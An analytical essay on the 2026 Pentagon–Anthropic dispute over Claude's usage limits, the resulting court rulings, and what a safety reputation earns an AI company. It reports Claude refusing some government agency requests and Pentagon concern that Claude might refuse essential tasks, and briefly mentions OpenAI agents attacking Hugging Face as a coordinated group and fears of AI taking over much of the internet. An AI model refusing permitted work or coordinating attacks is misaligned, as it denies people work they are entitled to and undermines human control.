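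## What the US government's dispute with Anthropic shows about political risk

In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The company's shares weren't publicly traded then, so an event study can't measure what the order cost it. But the lawsuits that followed put emails, memos and sworn statements from both sides on the public record.

The dispute was over how the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, could use Anthropic's Claude models. The Pentagon wanted to use them for anything lawful, but Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which a weapon picks a target and attacks it without a person deciding.

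### From a contract to an ultimatum

Both restrictions were in place for about two years without causing trouble. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic had gained a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million.

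That fall, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. It thought Claude wasn't reliable enough to choose targets, though better models might be one day. On surveillance, it argued that the law hadn't kept up with AI, so a promise to obey the law wouldn't solve the problem. For example, an agency can legally buy records of people's movements, and a model could combine them into a file on almost everyone.

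On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and an essential supplier.

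Amodei publicly refused on February 26, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then accused the company of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal", ordered the designation, and told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

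The contract talks continued even after Hegseth formally signed the designation on March 3. The next day, Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the memo justifying it, emailed Amodei, "I think we are very close here."

### What the designation does

The Pentagon relied on two laws. Congress passed the first in 2010 because it feared that foreign spies and other enemies would tamper with the military's most sensitive computer systems. That law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert such a system. The second, from 2018, covers information technology across the government and refers to "any person" who may sabotage or otherwise manipulate it.

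Under either law, officials can refuse a supplier's products and stop other contractors from using them in the work the law covers. They must first decide that this is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026) notes that the designation more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments. When the Northern District of California (2026) first blocked the government's actions in March, it said the designation had never before been applied to an American company.

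Neither law gave Hegseth the power to order the boycott he announced. Under his order, a company that used Claude for its customer service chatbot couldn't have sold boots to the army. The formal designations were much narrower, as the table shows.

| Government action | Whom it was meant to bind | What the courts decided |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | Every federal agency | District court: unlawful retaliation |
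| Hegseth's boycott | Every company doing business with the military | District court: unlawful, and the government conceded it had no legal basis |
| Designation under the 2010 law | The Pentagon and its contractors, for national security systems | District court: unlawful |
| Exclusion under the 2018 law | The Pentagon and its contractors, for the department's information systems | Appeals court: lawful, by 2–1 |

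### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9, one in California and one in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., where challenges under the 2018 law have to start. It quickly won a temporary order in California, but the appeals judges refused to suspend the exclusion while they considered the case. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with how the military obtains AI during a war.

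On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the punishment would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the punishment. The government could still have won by proving it would have taken the same action without that speech.

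The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract terms quietly. Lin wasn't convinced, because nobody at the Pentagon had recorded a supply-chain concern about Anthropic before the dispute became public. Michael had also written in his memo that the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also ruled that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before punishing it.

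The memo's main technical claim didn't hold up either. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. But Anthropic can't reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the Pentagon tests each new model before use. The government dropped the claim and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version, a risk that also exists with many other software suppliers.

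A month later, on September 25, the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the exclusion under the 2018 law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas focused on restrictions that Anthropic openly trains into Claude. These had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users more than once, so the Pentagon could reasonably worry that Claude would refuse an important task. Katsas also rejected the free speech claim, reasoning that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term.

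The main legal question was whether a supply-chain risk requires bad intent. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority read "manipulate" to include simply controlling how a product works, and "deny" to include declining to allow something. What mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was worried about "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". Anthropic had put its restrictions in a contract the Pentagon could read.

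CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, warns that this reading could apply to ordinary commercial terms. For example, a drone maker whose software prevents flights near airports controls how its product works and declines to allow some uses. The Pentagon would still have to find that excluding the company was necessary for national security and that no milder measure would be enough. But courts tend to defer to the military on both questions, so a supplier couldn't count on winning.

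The two rulings are partly compatible because only the 2010 law requires an "adversary", and only Lin had to judge Trump's order and Hegseth's boycott. But the courts disagree about why Hegseth acted on March 3 and how to interpret two earlier incidents.

In the first incident, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model instead of the government version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. In the second, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. Katsas thought the incidents left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Lin saw no evidence in either that Anthropic would sabotage anything. Both conclusions are reasonable, because a supplier can be unreliable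 for some military purposes without intending sabotage.

After Lin's ruling, Michael insisted that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*, 2026). He was right about the exclusion under the 2018 law, which Lin had no power to review.

On October 13, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the September ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings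 that had favored the executive branch. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, but they show that the September ruling may not be final.

### How the administration's position changed

Parts of the government wanted Anthropic's help again within weeks. On April 7, Anthropic announced it would make Mythos available for defending computer systems. Ten days later, Amodei met senior White House officials for what Anthropic called "productive and constructive" talks. News reports cited in Lin's ruling said the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos.

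Trump's tone softened too. In February he called Anthropic an "out-of-control, Radical Left AI company", but in April he told CNBC that a deal between Anthropic and the Pentagon was possible. By December, Anthropic and five other companies had agreed to hire outside auditors under his AI accord.

The most likely reason is that Mythos made Anthropic more useful to the government. Anthropic hadn't renounced its safety views or dropped its lawsuits. If usefulness was the reason, political risk depends partly on how easily the government can replace a company's product. In February, Hegseth said he had many other vendors to choose from, but that was harder to say about Mythos, which could find security flaws that rival models missed.

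But better relations with the White House didn't end Anthropic's political risk. In June, the government put export controls on the company's models, though it later lifted them. Export controls limit what a company can supply to foreign customers, while the supply-chain laws concern the government's own purchases, so winning a case about one doesn't protect a company from the other. The Pentagon also kept defending its exclusion of Anthropic in court all year, so an investor who relied on friendly remarks from the president would have misjudged the risk.

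### What the dispute cost

After Trump's order, eight federal agencies besides the Pentagon, including the Treasury and the State Department, moved to end their use of Claude, most within hours. Others suspended access while they waited for instructions.

The dispute also worried private customers, and more than 100 businesses contacted Anthropic about it. One partner, which paid Anthropic millions of dollars a year, switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. That agency has nothing to do with weapons, so Anthropic was already losing business unrelated to the original disagreement.

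Anthropic told the court that if the government's actions stood in full, they would cut its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related customers by 50–100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The company had a reason to estimate high, and nobody could test the estimate because Judge Lin blocked most of the measures 27 days after Trump's order. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue grew that spring, but Lin replied that growth after the injunction was weak evidence of what would have happened without it.

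Still, the estimate suggests that Anthropic expected to lose far more from the wider measures than from the Pentagon agreement itself. The agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, about 1.4% of the company's annualized revenue in October 2025. If "multiple billions" means at least $2 billion, the expected loss from the wider measures was at least 20 times the agreement's yearly value.

| Possible loss | Amount in a year |
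|---|---|
| The Pentagon agreement | At most $100 million |
| All the measures together, by Anthropic's estimate | At least $2 billion |

Hegseth's boycott was particularly dangerous to Anthropic because Amazon and Google, which are military contractors, also rent it the computing power it needs, sell access to Claude and own stakes in the company. If they had obeyed his order literally, Anthropic would have struggled to operate. Instead, Amazon, Google and Microsoft said they would keep offering Claude to customers for work unrelated to defense, judging correctly that Hegseth couldn't legally stop them. A smaller contractor that depended on the Pentagon might have decided that Claude wasn't worth the risk, even with the law on its side.

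Some of Anthropic's investors used their contacts in the administration to try to calm the dispute. A settlement that lost Anthropic one contract would have cost these investors much less than a boycott.

Consumers reacted differently. The day after Trump's order, Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American App Store, ahead of ChatGPT. The dispute probably explains most of that jump, though Claude had already been climbing since a Super Bowl advertisement earlier in the month. Free downloads bring in little money by themselves, and Anthropic sells mostly to businesses, which were the ones asking whether it was safe to remain customers.

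Taking a rival's place in a political dispute can also hurt a company. OpenAI gained a Pentagon deal, but some ChatGPT users deleted the app in protest. Sam Altman soon admitted that the announcement had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added stronger language against domestic surveillance.

### May a supplier limit what the military does?

The government's best argument is that elected officials should decide how it uses AI, because voters can remove a president who misuses surveillance or weapons but not the head of an AI company. The military also needs to know that its tools will work. If several suppliers each set their own limits, commanders would have to remember which model refuses which task, possibly during a battle.

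Anthropic agreed that the Pentagon makes military decisions. It claimed only the right to decide what it would sell, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court in May that the government can simply decline to buy a model that doesn't meet its needs (Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)).

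The Pentagon replied that declining to buy Claude wouldn't keep it out of products that other contractors supply. This is a reasonable concern, because a contractor might build Claude into a targeting system without the Pentagon knowing what Claude would refuse to do. That could justify a rule about Claude in military software, but it can't justify stopping the housing finance regulator from using Claude or telling a caterer on an army base to cancel its subscription.

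The argument about military control therefore supports ending the contract, and perhaps the narrow exclusion that the appeals court upheld. The boycott and the government-wide ban look much more like punishment. Trump and Hegseth described them in terms of the company's ideology and attitude, and Hegseth announced the designation before his department had done the risk analysis that was supposed to justify it.

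Whether or not the punishment was legal, it could deter other companies from similar disputes with the government. Trade groups told the court that their members feared similar treatment. Thirty-eight people who work at major AI companies said the government's actions would discourage experts from discussing the technology's risks. These filings supported Anthropic, but the fear is understandable because even a company that eventually wins in court will have spent months reassuring its customers.

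### Did the safety brand cause the dispute?

Anthropic's reputation for being more careful about safety than its rivals wasn't enough to start the dispute. The company already had that reputation in 2024 and 2025, when the Pentagon was clearing it for classified work and giving it contracts. The two sides were still negotiating civilly in December 2025, two months after David Sacks had accused the company of scaremongering and pushing "woke" AI.

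The immediate cause of the dispute was Anthropic's refusal to accept "all lawful uses" as a contract term. Any supplier that refused would probably have lost its contract, since Hegseth had ordered the same term into every AI contract. But Anthropic's refusal is hard to separate from its brand as a careful company. It told the court that removing the two limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". A company that had never promised to be careful could have dropped them with less embarrassment and less objection from its employees.

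OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon provides a rough comparison. OpenAI said the deal also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. If its protections were as strong as Anthropic's, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI what it had punished Anthropic for demanding, which would suggest that politics mattered a great deal. But OpenAI had accepted use for all lawful purposes and tied its limits largely to existing law, which Anthropic thought inadequate. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. If he was right, the Pentagon treated the two companies differently because they had agreed to different terms.

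In the same memo, Amodei gave three reasons for the Pentagon's hostility: Anthropic hadn't supported Trump, it had supported AI regulation, and it had kept to its two limits. The limits have the most evidence, because the deadline and the threats were all about the contract term. The appeals court expressly rejected support for regulation as a reason. The lack of support for Trump is hard to test as a reason, though it would help explain why Trump called a disagreement over a contract "radical left".

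I think Anthropic lost the contract because of its refusal, and that its reputation and politics made the punishment much larger. Hegseth's post mocked "effective altruism", a movement closely associated with worry about catastrophic AI risk, and accused Anthropic of "corporate virtue-signaling". Without that association, he could still have ended the contract, but it would have been harder to present a software supplier as an enemy of American principles.

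In his memo, Michael complained that Anthropic was using the negotiations for its "own public relations", which suggests another way the brand may have contributed to the dispute. A company can't earn a reputation for refusing dangerous work if nobody hears about the refusals, so it has a commercial reason to announce them. The Pentagon might have tolerated a quiet refusal more easily, but a quiet refusal would have done less for Anthropic's reputation.

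## What a reputation for safety earns and costs a company

Any AI company can call itself careful, and its customers have few ways to check. A hospital that buys a chatbot can test its answers, but it can't see how the maker trained the model, how well the maker protects it from theft, or what the maker would do if a test went badly the week before a launch. The hospital therefore has to judge the company largely by its public promises.

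### When a promise is worth believing

The economist Michael Spence studied a similar problem in 1973. Employers can't see directly which applicants are able, but a degree can tell them, even if it taught nothing useful, as long as able people find it easier to earn. Economists call an action like this a signal. A promise about safety works as a signal only if

cost to a careful company < benefit of being believed < cost to a careless company

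Suppose the promise is to let outside experts work inside the company and publish what they find. A careful company already keeps the records the experts want and has little to hide, so the promise costs it $20 million a year. A careless company would have to hire people, fix problems and explain embarrassing findings, which would cost it $60 million a year. All the numbers here are invented, and the table gives them in millions of dollars a year.

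| Situation | Benefit of being believed | Cost if careful | Cost if careless | Who gains by promising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few customers care about safety | 10 | 20 | 60 | Nobody |
| Some customers care | 40 | 20 | 60 | Careful companies only |
| Most customers care | 80 | 20 | 60 | Both, until customers catch on |
| Most care, and the government punishes the promise by 30 | 80 | 50 | 90 | Careful companies only |
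| Most care, and the government punishes it by 70 | 80 | 90 | 130 | Nobody |

As AI safety gets more attention, a safety promise becomes worthwhile first for careful companies and then for careless ones that copy it. Customers would eventually notice the copying and pay less for the promise. Suppose there are three careful companies and three careless ones, and customers pay in proportion to the chance that a company making the promise is careful. If only the careful companies make it, each gains $80 million and keeps $60 million after costs. If one careless company copies them, the chance falls to three in four and the benefit falls to $60 million, so the careful companies each keep $40 million and the copier only breaks even. A second copier would lose money.

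A $30 million punishment drives the copier out, so customers can believe the promise again. But each careful company now keeps only $30 million, less than it kept when it had a copier. Political punishment can therefore make a safety promise both more believable and less profitable, and a large enough punishment stops everyone from making it.

Anthropic's refusal to drop its two limits for the Pentagon is the closest real case. Anthropic estimated that the government's response could cost it billions of dollars, so the refusal is good evidence that it will pay to keep those limits. The refusal is much weaker evidence about other promises, such as whether Anthropic would hold back a profitable model.

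Statements about safety are easy to copy. In September 2026, Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down. Goertzel (2026) reports in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* that Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly endorsed the call, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it more cautiously. A careless company gives up almost nothing by endorsing such a call, so an endorsement can't help a customer tell the companies apart.

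Amodei wants rivals to copy Anthropic's practices. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company adopts a responsible practice and others match it to keep up. If rivals match Anthropic, the practice no longer signals that Anthropic is safer than they are, which could hurt its brand. The practice may still make AI safer for everyone, provided the rivals actually carry it out.

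### Customers, staff and lawmakers

Anthropic's sales to businesses have grown rapidly. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, reports revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. But Anthropic already had its reputation for caution in 2025, so that reputation alone can't explain the thirteenfold increase.

Growth then slowed. Mowshowitz puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second quarter. The nine-month total implies that revenue had more than doubled in the second quarter. He says growth slowed mostly because people disliked several versions of Claude and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Customers apparently care a lot about which model works best at the moment. A reputation for safety could still help Anthropic get onto a bank's shortlist, but that would be hard to see in the revenue figures.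 Many business customers also mean something narrower by "safe", such as a model that won't leak their data.

There is better evidence that a reputation for safety attracts staff. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that many of the company's recruits came because of a responsible practice. He asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and says this "almost without fail" makes those companies more interested in the practice. He is describing his own success, but outside data points the same way. In 2025 the venture capital firm SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way.

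Some of those engineers may simply have expected Anthropic's shares to rise faster. SignalFire also found that Anthropic had kept 80% of its employees after two years, compared with 67% at OpenAI and 78% at Google DeepMind. DeepMind's rate was almost as high as Anthropic's, though it presented itself as the safe choice much less.

People who join a company because of a promise are also likely to object when they think the company has broken it. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several prominent safety researchers broke with Anthropic in 2026. Some argued that it had pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Jacob Coxon, who had resigned in September, spoke to more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters. Days earlier,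 a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

Reputation may also give a company influence over rules. In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to "embedded evaluators", outside experts with roughly the access of an employee. By his account, the White House Accord recommended similar steps for the whole industry seventeen days later. That is little time for one essay to change an agreement that several companies had to sign, so the idea may already have been in the draft. Anthropic's $40 million in political donations makes it even harder to tell what influences lawmakers. A reputation for worrying about AI also doesn't persuade everyone, since the White House pushed back on the essay's call to slow down.

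### From $965 billion to $1.5 trillion

Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in May, according to SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*. In November it sold shares to the public at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. It had first suggested a price of $70 to $78. It sold 980 million shares, up from a planned 825 million, then another 147 million through its banks. Seven business partners, including Google and Nvidia, bought $26 billion of non-voting shares at the same price. Together, these sales raised about $119.5 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026).

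SAN argued before Anthropic's offering that a premium valuation would show that the market prefers safety to speed. To find such a premium, an analyst would need to compare Anthropic with a company that has the same models, customers and revenue but no reputation for caution. No such company exists, so the best available check is whether Anthropic's valuation grew faster than its revenue.

| | May 2026 | November 2026 | Change |
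|---|---|---|---|
| Valuation | $965 billion | $1.5 trillion | +55% |
| Revenue, at a yearly rate | $47 billion | $67 billion | +43% |
| Valuation divided by revenue | 20.5 | 22.3 | +9% |

The November rate is four times third-quarter revenue, and the May rate is the company's annualized figure, so the two may not be exactly comparable. Still, revenue growth accounts for most of the rise. The remaining 9% has several possible causes, including model quality. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, released nine days before Anthropic set its share price, got a record score on a combined index of benchmarks. An investor who bought shares because of that model would have pushed up the valuation without considering safety.

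The commitments behind the reputation could also have lowered the share price. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might discount the stock because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, with duties to more than its shareholders. PitchBook (2026), a research firm, scored Anthropic's governance at 8.0 before the filing, but thought the details could move the score as low as 5.5 and no higher than 8.5. If trust among customers and staff raises Anthropic's value while investors' lack of control lowers it, the share price shows only the net effect.

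### Promises under pressure

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the dangerous abilities a model might gain and the safeguards each would require. The company promised to pause training if a model's abilities outpaced those safeguards. It then had little revenue to lose by pausing.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It added published safety goals and regular risk reports. Anthropic said it would still delay development, but in narrower circumstances, when it led the race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant. It argued that if it stopped while others continued, less careful companies would set the pace.

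That argument is reasonable, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when it already had rivals. The company had hoped that rivals and governments would adopt similar limits, and mostly they hadn't. Stopping had also become much more expensive. In the same week that it gave up the pause, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and accepted a large risk to keep two other limits, so customers who trusted both promises equally would have been wrong about the pause.

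Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his first essay on slowing down, four days after Coxon resigned. He wrote that he had changed his mind because AI was now speeding up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face as a coordinated group. He feared that a similar group could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. But Anthropic took only the first of his three steps alone, which was to admit the embedded evaluators. The second step depended on other companies and the third on other governments.

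Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the share sale. He also attacked Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, who work inside banks but are backed by the government's power to punish. An evaluator from METR can report a broken promise but can't fine anyone for it. Even so, embedded evaluators fit the signalling model quite well, because they are riskier for a company with something to hide. That risk would be greater if a bad report carried a penalty.

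Mowshowitz concluded from the October share filing that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. By his reading, the company's central business plan was to have AI improve AI, and it expected to lose to its rivals if that failed. Anthropic did later take some steps alone. On November 30, Amodei said it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), no particular incident prompted the decision. Nolan adds that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

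The company also said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first.

These steps would probably gain very little time by themselves. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

| Step | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
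| Putting off one training run by six weeks | 2–3 days, for dangerous capabilities |
| A 14-day wait after every new model | About 2 weeks, for full automation of AI research |
| A 60–90-day wait after every new model | About 2 months, for full automation of AI research |

The six weeks shrink to a few days because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. When training starts in January, the company can use whatever its researchers have learned since November, which makes up for much of the delay. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. The forecasts are very uncertain. The group wants a far longer slowdown, but it praised the 14-day wait as useful practice.

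Shareholders didn't seem to mind. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, adding more than $100 billion to the company's value. This may not mean that investors reward caution, though that interpretation would suit Anthropic.

But rumors had spread over the weekend that the company had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Investors may have bought the shares because they thought Anthropic's unreleased models were extraordinary. They may also have noticed how small the delay was. The shares were already moving a lot. They closed at $88.91 on their second day (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*), fell below $83 the following week, and had reached $98.85 by early trading on November 30 (Parekh, 2026, *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*). With only six earlier days of trading for comparison, an event study couldn't establish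 how much of the rise was unusual.

The rise does count against the prediction that public shareholders would punish any delay at once. A six-month delay that let OpenAI take Anthropic's customers would be a much harder test.

### Who can overrule whom

Ordinary shareholders can neither stop Anthropic's managers from breaking a safety promise nor force them to break one. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five classes of stock, only one of which the public can buy. Most of the control lies with the seven co-founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company.

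| Who | What they control | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| The Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | A board committee can contest one of the four |
| The co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, enough to elect the other three directors | If most of them can't agree, their votes follow the public's |
| Employees | Decide the contested seat | They vote only on a few matters |
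| Public shareholders | At most 49.9% of the general vote | The founders can outvote them |

The Trust's main power is to choose directors. If Amodei wanted to release a model that the Trust considered too dangerous, the four directors it chose could outvote the other three and replace him as chief executive. The founders' 50.1% wouldn't help him, because it doesn't apply to the Trust's seats.

The employees could change that result. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), relaying TechCrunch, explains that one of the four seats has its own rule. If the Trust picks a new director for that seat, or removes the current one without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and ask employees to vote. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, sits on that committee. If the director in that seat sided with the founders and the employees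 kept him there, the founders would have four votes out of seven. As Mowshowitz points out, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust in this way.

In October the Trust lacked even a formal majority on the board because one of its four seats was empty, leaving three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by others. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that under the rules before the share sale, the chief executive, Amodei, broke ties. The Trust could fix this by filling the seat, but it would have had to do so before a dispute with him.

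The trustees choose their own successors. The agreement that governs the Trust isn't public, so outsiders can't be sure who could dissolve it. Its members in October were a global health executive, a national security expert, a physicist and Ben Bernanke, former chairman of the Federal Reserve. Mowshowitz thinks the group looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. People with distinguished careers elsewhere may be harder to intimidate, but they might have to rely on Anthropic's staff to tell them when a model is dangerous.

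A board can have the legal power to overrule a chief executive and still lose, as OpenAI's did. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recalls that its directors fired Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, for not being "consistently candid" with them. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman was back within four days. Most of the directors who had removed him left. At Anthropic, the share sale made many employees rich, which gives them a reason to side with whoever protects the share price. But many also joined for the company's mission, so nobody can be confident how they would vote.

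Once the number of remaining founders has stayed below three for 90 days, their special share disappears. Directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which slows any outsider's attempt to take over the board. The Trust's share has no expiry date, so its power should grow as the founders leave, unless somebody uses a provision that the public hasn't seen.

### Companies with other reputations

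OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to develop AI for everyone's benefit. Since a restructuring in October 2025, its business has been a public benefit corporation like Anthropic, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints its directors. The Foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model. Formally, this gives the Foundation more control over OpenAI than Anthropic's Trust has over Anthropic. But at the time of the restructuring, nearly the same people sat on both boards, so the Foundation's board had little independence from the board it was supposed to oversee.

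OpenAI has also had trouble keeping its promises. In 2023 it pledged that a team working on how to control superintelligence would get a fifth of the computing power the company had secured, then broke up the team within a year.

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR was handled, and replied that talking to METR was the job.

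Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share. A company needs rules about its secrets, and even an evaluator's access depends on staff following them. But the three also said they feared the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If so, OpenAI has made its safety promises harder to believe, even if its account is accurate, because customers and evaluators depend on employees to say when a company isn't keeping its promises.

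Safe Superintelligence made a more extreme promise. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded it in 2024 to build a safe superintelligence and sell nothing until then. Giving up all revenue is an expensive way to signal a commitment to safety, and investors still valued the company at $32 billion in April 2025. They may have been paying more for Sutskever's research record than for his caution. In a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the open letter that AI company employees signed in July, he wrote that the world should build tools to slow the riskiest capabilities "before we need them". His company has published very little about how it works, so its reputation depends almost entirely on trust in him.

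Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, took the opposite approach. It promoted its Grok models as less restricted and less politically correct than their rivals. In January 2026, Grok's users flooded X with sexualized images of real people. Regulators in several countries opened investigations, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and xAI then restricted its image tool. A reputation for having few limits can attract customers whom other companies refuse and prevent quarrels with officials who dislike limits. But a company with that reputation gets little sympathy when something goes wrong.

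SpaceX still went public in June at $1.77 trillion, more than Anthropic was worth in November, so Anthropic's valuation doesn't prove that investors reward safety. Nor does SpaceX's valuation prove that they reward the lack of it, because the company also launches rockets and sells satellite internet.

### Grades from outsiders

Independent ratings should make it harder for companies to make false promises about safety. The best known is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 pause letter. The institute's staff collect public documents and send the companies a questionnaire. A panel of outside experts uses this material to grade each company in six areas, such as risk assessment, current harms and governance, and the institute averages the grades.

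SaferAI, a French nonprofit, compares companies' published risk policies with good practice in other dangerous industries. It scores how well a company identifies risks, decides how much risk to accept, reduces risk and assigns responsibility for it. The table shows SaferAI's scores from July 2025 and the Future of Life Institute's grades from December 2025.

| Company | AI Safety Index | SaferAI |
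|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 35% |
| OpenAI | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C | 20% |
| xAI | D | 18% |

Anthropic came first or joint first in both ratings, but OpenAI was so close behind that a customer would be unwise to choose between them on this basis. Google DeepMind was close to the leaders in one rating and not far above xAI in the other. No company got better than a D in the Future of Life Institute's existential safety category, which covers plans to keep control of AI that is at least as capable as people.

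The ratings depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. A company that writes a detailed policy and ignores it could outscore one that is careful but secretive, which makes Safe Superintelligence particularly hard to judge. Grades also go out of date. Anthropic received both of these grades before it dropped its promise to pause.

A company can lead such a table without being safe, so Anthropic could be the most careful of the frontier companies and still deserve its 35%. The coalition that called Anthropic unsafe judged its safety relative to the danger, while a customer choosing a supplier compares it with OpenAI and xAI.
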